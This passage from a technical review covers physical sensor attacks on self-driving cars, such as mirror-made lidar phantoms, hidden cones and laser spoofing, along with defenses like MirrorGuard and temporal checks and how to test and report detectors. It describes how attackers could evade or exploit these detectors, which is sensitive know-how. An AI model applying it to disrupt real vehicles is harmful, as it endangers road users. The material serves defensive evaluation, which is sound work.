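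*Seeing is Deceiving* argues that a fusion system cannot easily reject such a phantom, because an object that appears only in the lidar data looks like an ordinary camera failure. That is plausible at night, but the road tests took place in daylight on dry ground, where a camera should rarely miss a car a few meters ahead. A threshold adjusted for light and distance might therefore have caught the mismatch. The researchers describe such a consistency monitor but did not build one.

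The assumption that only the lidar records the phantom also needs testing. An ordinary mirror reflects visible light by the same law as laser light, so a camera mounted near the lidar could record the reflected car in the same direction, and stereo cameras would measure the same false distance. If a camera network classified that reflection as a car, one cheap object would have produced a matching phantom in both sensors, which a cone or a printed board can't do. This is reasoning from optics, and the study reports no test of the phantom with an ordinary camera. The study's thermal camera showed no heat at the phantom's position.

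The researchers also hid a traffic cone from a stationary car's lidar by placing a mirror in front of the cone. From most viewpoints, the mirror would also block the camera's view of the cone, so there might be no mismatch to detect in that case either.

### Removing the mirror's phantoms

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, built a defense against the phantoms, and several of them had worked on the attack. It uses no camera. Instead of setting a general tolerance for disagreement, it looks for three physical traces of a mirror:

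- Every phantom point lies in a direction that passes through the mirror's surface.
- The mirror is opaque, so the lidar can't have measured anything directly behind it.
- The light meets the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo keeps only ρ² of its power, so the phantom looks dark.

The software finds large flat surfaces, tracks anything that seems to lie behind them, and deletes its points once several scans confirm the pattern. On nine recordings from the original road tests, it removed 96.3% of the phantom points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were phantom points. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points.

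| Test | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans with the phantom in the car's path, largest mirror | 41 of 85 | 1 of 85 |
| Simulated drives in which the car stopped | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Simulated drives in which a following car hit it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first row depends on grouping lidar points into obstacles. This method could expose an altered cone, but here it also makes the car brake for reflections. On the same kind of recordings, across all mirror sizes, the CenterPoint network labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans.

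Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every setting. They made the phantom about twice as bright to defeat the darkness test. The share of points removed fell to 89% on the real recordings and 82% in simulation, but the simulated car still didn't stop. A version without the darkness test removed 89% of the points on the real recordings however bright the phantom was.

Despite the high point counts, the evidence on false removals is limited. MirrorGuard removed nothing from the car's path in the two public city drives without an attack, but those drives contain only 459 scans, about 46 seconds at 10 scans a second. Even if the scans were independent, a true error rate of 0.65% per scan, or about four errors a minute, would produce no errors in 459 scans 5% of the time. Attack-free simulations added 4,844 scans with no removals. Bouferroum and colleagues say that glass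 facades and wet roads, where harmless reflections are most likely, still need a dedicated test.

The defense covers phantoms created by flat, stationary mirrors, but not hidden objects, curved or moving mirrors, or bad weather. All nine attack recordings come from one site and one lidar, at about 8 km/h. In simulations at 35 km/h, the filter missed the phantom in two drives because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the filter needs four. Suspicious points also reach the driving software 0.73 seconds late, and a car at 20 km/h travels 4 meters in that time.

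### Responding without knowing which sensor is wrong

MirrorGuard can delete points because a mirror leaves traces in the lidar data itself. A mismatch between a camera and a lidar does not, on its own, show which sensor is wrong. The odd-one-out network could identify the altered input partly because it had three inputs to compare. With two, an obstacle that only the lidar detects may be a phantom or a real pedestrian whom the camera missed.

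Ordinary failures usually outnumber attacks, so an obstacle that only the lidar detects is probably real, and ignoring it is risky. For example, if the lidar data contains 10,000 obstacles, of which the camera misses 100 real ones and an attacker has faked one, then 100 of the 101 lidar-only obstacles are real. *Seeing is Deceiving* suggests lowering the confidence of the suspect detection, or slowing down until later readings resolve the conflict. Slowing down is safer, because lowering confidence requires knowing which detection is suspect.

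The table compares four responses to a disputed obstacle.

| Response | If the obstacle is real | If it is a phantom | Harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the nearer obstacle | Usually avoids a collision | Brakes or swerves as the attacker intended | Needless braking, as hard as for a real obstacle |
| Slow down | Shortens the braking distance and gains time | Limits the disruption | Lost time and some risk from traffic behind |
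| Stop | Avoids a collision if the alarm comes early enough | Gives the attacker a stopped car | Rear-end collisions and blocked traffic |
| Hand over to a person | Works only if the person reacts in time | The person may see that the road is empty | Distraction, and less attention to later alarms |

Trusting the nearer obstacle works well against an attacker who hides objects from one sensor, because the car still acts on the other sensor's report. It is the worst rule against phantoms, because a false obstacle in either sensor can stop the car. Even a brief stop can cause a rear-end collision. In Bouferroum and colleagues' simulations, the car halted for a median of 0.88 seconds, and the following car, which reacted after 1.75 seconds, hit it every time.

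Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing by 30%, from 60 to 42 km/h, halves it from about 20 meters to 10. Handing control to a person is slower. If the person needs five seconds to take over, a car at 60 km/h travels 83 meters first, and a robotaxi has no driver to ask. The car therefore needs a safe response of its own, at least until a person takes control.

A car can use different thresholds for different responses. It could slow gently at a small mismatch and brake hard only at a large or lasting one. Gentle slowing might be tolerable at 4.5 false alarms an hour, but emergency stops would not be.

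### Attacks that exploit the defense

If the car stops at every alarm, an attacker who wants to stop it needs only a conspicuous mismatch, not a convincing phantom, and a tighter threshold makes the attack easier. The attacker may not even need to fool a sensor. Bouferroum and colleagues cite earlier work in which cardboard boxes beside the road caused cautious planning software to keep the car stopped permanently.

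A defense that deletes objects can do worse harm, because an attacker who can only add points can use it to hide a real car. The CARLO filter rejects objects that many lidar points seem to have passed through, so Hallyburton and colleagues put false points behind real cars. When they scattered 200 points at random, CARLO discarded the real car in about 40% of cases at 50 meters. The attack works better at long range because a distant car covers fewer laser beams, so the false points make up a larger share of the total.

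The experiment used edited recordings, so it doesn't show how often a real laser would succeed. A detector that responds to a suspicious-looking object only by slowing the car would avoid this outcome, since the object stays on the list.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard for a similar weakness by placing a real object next to the phantom in simulated scenes. The filter removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's, which is reassuring for those scenes.

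### Checks over time

Checks over time also constrain attacks, since a phantom must appear somewhere plausible and move like a real object. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes finding the faulty sensor the same way, by checking which sensor's readings depart from how the scene was expected to develop.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) introduced a check called 3D-TC2. It uses 20 earlier lidar frames to predict what should occupy each part of the road, then compares the prediction with the detected objects. It flags a detected car if the prediction shows mostly empty background in the car's area. Cho and colleagues later developed ADoPT, which works on the points themselves. It moves the earlier points forward to the present and looks for clusters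 in the current frame that have no counterpart among them.

Cho and colleagues compared both checks with CARLO on frames containing points that attackers had added to form a dense, recognizable object. The two rows for 3D-TC2 show results with different object detection networks.

| Check | Clean frames flagged | False cars caught | False cyclists caught | False pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
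| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked frames about equally often, so its alarm was almost useless for telling them apart. ADoPT did far better, but its 4.5% false positive rate still means 27 false alarms a minute at 10 frames a second. For sparse clusters of false points, the rate was 9.3%.

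Those two rates come from different settings, because Cho and colleagues tuned ADoPT separately for dense and sparse attacks. On the road, the type of attack isn't known in advance. If a car ran both versions, the combined false positive rate could reach 13.8%. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to process a frame, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 meters. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original detection accuracy.

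Both checks were tested on false objects that appeared in a single frame after clean frames, which is the easiest case for a check that relies on history. You et al. left attacks over several frames to future work. Cho et al. suggest, but did not test, that ADoPT could delete each false object as it appears, so that the object never builds up a history. An attacker could also start the phantom far away and bring it closer, as Hallyburton et al. did in a scenario that began at 40 meters, where CARLO could hardly distinguish false objects from real ones.

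The laser's imprecision may help the defender. At 10 frames a second, the 35-centimeter jumps that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured would look like sudden movement at 3.5 meters per second, which a strict motion check might detect. Nobody has reported the false alarm rate of a check that strict.

Hidden objects are another gap. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to notice an object that vanishes abruptly, but not one hidden from the start, such as an altered cone that the network never detected.

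Mirror phantoms also tend to move smoothly, because the reflection changes steadily as the car drives past. Bouferroum and colleagues applied the tests behind CARLO and ADoPT to 191 real mirror phantoms, using tight boxes around the objects and a simplified version of ADoPT, and neither test flagged any of them.

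## Running and reporting a physical test

No published study appears to have tested a camera–lidar mismatch detector against a physical attack by someone who knew how the detector worked, so anyone who needs that evidence will probably have to run the test themselves.

Physical tests of the attacks alone are uncommon too. Of the 48 attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only 15 included real-world testing and only 7 targeted fusion. Sixteen proposed multiple sensors or fusion as a defense but gave no evidence that the proposed fusion would stop the attack they studied. In the 2025 review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localization were against systems that used sensor fusion.

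Neither review counts tests on whole vehicles. The closest figures are older. According to *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), 25.4% of studies measured an effect on driving, such as a collision, but only 7.4% of studies of attacks on camera object detection did. Researchers can measure such effects in a simulator, so the share of studies that used a real car is presumably lower.

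The label "physical" doesn't guarantee a physical test either. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 29 attacks on visual perception and classes 14 of them as physical, but it gives real-world data for only 4 of those 14. The other ten entries name simulators, recorded datasets or images from the web. (The column lists datasets, so it may leave out some road tests.)

Khan and colleagues blame both the cost of road tests and the common simulators, which don't model details such as camera saturation or a lidar's pulse timing.

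### Defining the attacker

A test plan should state the attacker's goal as something the car does, then name the attack channel and the conditions. For example, "make an approaching robotaxi hit a parked car at 40 km/h, using printed boards, in daylight" is specific enough to test, unlike "fool the perception system", which could describe many different outcomes.

An adaptive attacker then searches for the best settings that the channel allows:

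maximize over θ in Θ: mean over t of [L_task(x_t(θ)) − λ · s(x_t(θ))].

Here θ is whatever the attacker can set, such as the colors of a printed pattern, and Θ is the set of all possible settings. x_t(θ) is the resulting camera and lidar data under conditions t (a particular distance, light level and position in the lane). As in the joint digital attack, L_task measures the perception error, s is the disagreement score and λ sets the balance between them, but here the attacker chooses θ and can't edit pixels or lidar points directly.

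The simulated data must stay within the physical limits of the attack channel. Paint can't move a lidar point, and a projector can't darken the road. False points from a laser lie along the lidar's own beams and include the timing errors of a real device.

The evaluator should measure Θ on real equipment. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out that earlier studies of false lidar objects assumed an attacker could place points in a chosen pattern, but none had measured how accurately this could be done. In their tests, it was possible on only one older lidar model. An attack that relies on impossible settings makes a detector look worse than it is, and limits that are too strict make it look better than it is.

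An attacker who knows about the detector may also think of a different strategy, which varying λ would not reveal. The lidar defense SVF survived its designers' adaptive attack and then failed against false points placed behind real cars. The test record should therefore include how many people tried to beat the detector, for how long, and which strategies they tried.

### An order of attackers

The table runs roughly from the least control over the sensor data to the most.

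| Attacker | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, unaware of the detector | A printed patch optimized against the camera network | The detector catches this known attack under the tested conditions |
| One sensor, aware of the detector | The same kind of patch, optimized to keep the disagreement score low | Attackers with this channel, equipment and amount of effort found no way past the detector |
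| One shared object | An altered cone that both networks miss | The car as a whole copes with the object; the detector deserves credit only if the car fails without it |
| Two devices | A projected figure with matching false lidar points | Coordinated phantoms failed at the tested speeds, light levels and viewing positions |
| Unrestricted data editing | False data in both streams | Nothing about security; a pass points to a fault in the test |

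The last row is an upper bound on what any attacker could do, since an attacker with unlimited control of both streams can always get past a usable detector. If the detector seems to stop this attacker, the attack software is probably too weak, and its failures under physical limits then mean little. This test needs only a computer, so it makes sense to run it first and then tighten the limits step by step to see how much control the attack requires.

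Passing a test against one attacker doesn't show that a detector works against the others. It might catch every projected phantom but miss an altered cone. A team that has tested only against attackers unaware of the detector has no basis for calling it "robust to physical attacks".

### From recordings to a closed track

An evaluator can use rendered or replayed data to try thousands of settings with little effort and discard the ones that fail. But replay can't show a collision, because a recording doesn't change when the car brakes. Showing one requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions affect what its sensors record next. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that runs such tests first on simulated software, then with real hardware and finally with a real vehicle. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks.

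The test should use the version of the software that drives the car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of detected objects and may not predict the motion of objects that move too slowly. These features can defeat an attack that works on a chain of research networks. Tracking software also tolerates occasional missed detections. If an attack has an 80% chance of hiding a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames, the network still has an 89% chance of detecting the pedestrian at least once in ten frames.

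Besides missed detections, the evaluator needs to record collisions, the closest distance to the target, and every needless stop or hard braking.

For their lidar attacks on a moving car, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a private road with exclusive permission. A licensed driver drove the car, the team kept people off the road, and anyone who might be exposed to the laser wore protective goggles. They worked only at night and limited the closed-loop removal tests to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site.

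Precautions like these are necessary, but they limit what a detector test can show. Cameras work less well in the dark, so a detector that compares camera with lidar also needs daylight runs. Low speed gives a slow detector extra time: a car covers the last 7 meters in 5 seconds at 5 km/h and in 0.4 seconds at 60 km/h. Testers can get around the speed problem by splitting the test in two. In one part, a human driver approaches at full speed and steers away at a fixed point, which shows when the alarm comes. In the other, low-speed runs against a soft target show how the car responds to the alarm.

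### Controls

The most basic control is the same object without the adversarial shape or pattern. When Cao and colleagues tested their miniature adversarial cone on an older lidar network, 3 of its 17 successes came at positions where the ordinary cone also went undetected, so only the other 14 can be attributed to the altered shape.

For a laser or projector, the equivalent control is the same equipment in place but switched off, because a tripod beside the road might itself make a cautiously programmed car slow down.

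Attacks meant for both sensors also need to be tested against each sensor alone. If the projected image has the same effect without the false lidar points, the experiment shows only a camera attack, however well the two devices were synchronized. An evaluator can't physically separate a solid object's effect on the camera from its effect on the lidar, but can combine altered data from one sensor with ordinary data from the other, as Cui and colleagues did with their digital cone.

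The third comparison is with the detector switched off. Suppose the car hits the target in 12 of 20 runs without the detector and in 3 of 20 with it. The detector then prevented roughly 9 of 12 collisions, or 75%. Reporting that it stopped 17 of 20 attacks, or 85%, would credit it with about 8 attacks that would have failed anyway. The test also needs drives with the detector on and no attack, to count the needless stops it causes.

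All of these runs should use the same alarm threshold, set beforehand. Mixing the conditions in random order keeps a change in the light from affecting only one condition.

### How much a success rate shows

Cao and colleagues' main result with the miniature cone was that both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate p at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

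190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p ≈ 0.68. The upper end, where 18 or fewer successes would be equally unlikely, is about 0.99.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% |
| 100 of 100 | 96–100% |

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence of a low miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks, an evaluator needs 299 independent attacks without a miss, because a detector that misses 1% would catch all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05.

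A small test can still show that an effect exists. At 18 of the 20 positions, the networks detected the ordinary cone and missed the altered one, and at one position they did the reverse. If the altered shape made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 13,000 tests. The shape therefore almost certainly mattered, although its true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

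Those calculations treat the positions as independent samples, which is reasonable because Cao and colleagues chose them at random. But all the positions were in one small square and every trial used the same printed cone, so the interval doesn't apply to other distances or a second print.

Frames from the same drive are not independent. If each drive contributes m frames, and the results of any two frames from one drive have correlation ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

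n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 frames are worth about 48. Cao and colleagues' full-size cube escaped lidar detection in 107 of 108 frames. Treating the frames as independent would give an interval of 95% to almost 100%, but they all came from one vehicle and one cube, so that interval is much too narrow.

The safest unit to count is a complete approach, with the equipment re-aimed each time. Repeating the test on different days and with separately printed objects would show whether the result depends on one lucky setup.

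### An untested claim of difficulty

Some defenses rely on the argument that an adaptive attack would be too hard to carry out physically. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, February 2026) makes this argument for a camera-only detector. The detector compares overlapping camera views and consecutive frames, then labels the current images as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, colored strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or false objects added digitally.

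Sahu and colleagues simulated all three attacks by editing images in a driving simulator. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had been trained on the same three attacks, and all the test samples came from one simulated route about 1.1 kilometers long. Even if the 1,780 clean samples were independent, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.17%, or about two a minute at the simulator's 20 frames a second.

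They acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing about the detector. They argue that background noise and stray radio waves would make it hard for an adaptive attacker to produce the very precise sound or electromagnetic signals needed. They leave adaptive attacks and real-world tests to future work.

The argument is plausible for sound and electromagnetic interference, but it doesn't apply to the digital attack. An attacker who can edit the images doesn't have to overcome background noise and could optimize against the detector directly. Sahu and colleagues could have tested such an attack in the simulator.

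Sahu and colleagues' driving results also show the risk of relying on single runs. One driving network scored 0.3 out of 100 when strong interference affected every frame, 100 when it affected every fourth frame, and 22 when it affected every eleventh. Another scored 74 without an attack and 100 under several of them. Each score appears to come from one drive. The team suggests that the distortion covered important parts of the scene in some runs and missed them in others.

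To support a claim that an attack is physically difficult, an evaluator has to compare the precision the attack needs with the precision that real equipment achieves. The evaluator can estimate the needed precision in simulation by optimizing the attack against both the perception model and the detector, then adding increasing random error to the signal until the attack stops working. Finding the achievable precision requires measurements on a real device. The same device should also succeed with the detector off. Otherwise, its failure against the detector may only mean that the researchers built it badly.

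The physical difficulty of lidar spoofing can depend heavily on the sensor. For lidars that randomize their pulse timing, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues calculated that a false point's distance would vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 meters on one model and 110 meters on another. If a depth check tolerates errors of 3 meters and the variation follows a normal distribution around the intended distance, about 95% of false points would pass on the first lidar and 2% on the second. The attack could fairly be called "physically difficult" only on the second lidar, and only if it depends on predicting the pulses.

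### Limits that went out of date

In 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* warned that better equipment could raise its limit of 60 false points. Later studies nevertheless used the next reported limit, 200 points in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, as their standard assumption until Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues passed 6,000. Testing a defense against 200 points can't show whether it would stop 6,000.

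Attackers can get around a limit by changing their technique as well as by using better equipment. An early removal attack blinded the lidar with a continuous laser and hid a metal plate about 40 centimeters wide for less than 4 seconds. Matching the later high-frequency attack with a continuous laser would have required a stronger laser diode than any on sale. The later attack avoided this need by using pulses.

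A published limit can also overstate the danger, because sensors improve. Nagata and colleagues say their 2026 attack depends on knowing the lidar's scan pattern and may work less well on newer models with randomized timing or pulse fingerprints. But they also suggest relaying the lidar's own pulses, which wouldn't depend on its timing in the same way. In April 2026, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* still described existing protections against removal attacks as insufficient.

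A test result should include the date, the exact sensor models and software versions, and the measured capability of the attack equipment. A new sensor, a retrained network or a stronger published attack is a reason to repeat the test. Evaluators can also use replayed data to simulate attacks that current equipment can't produce, for example with ten times as many false points or a tenth of the timing error. The result should stay valid longer if the detector fails only well beyond today's limits than if it fails just past them.
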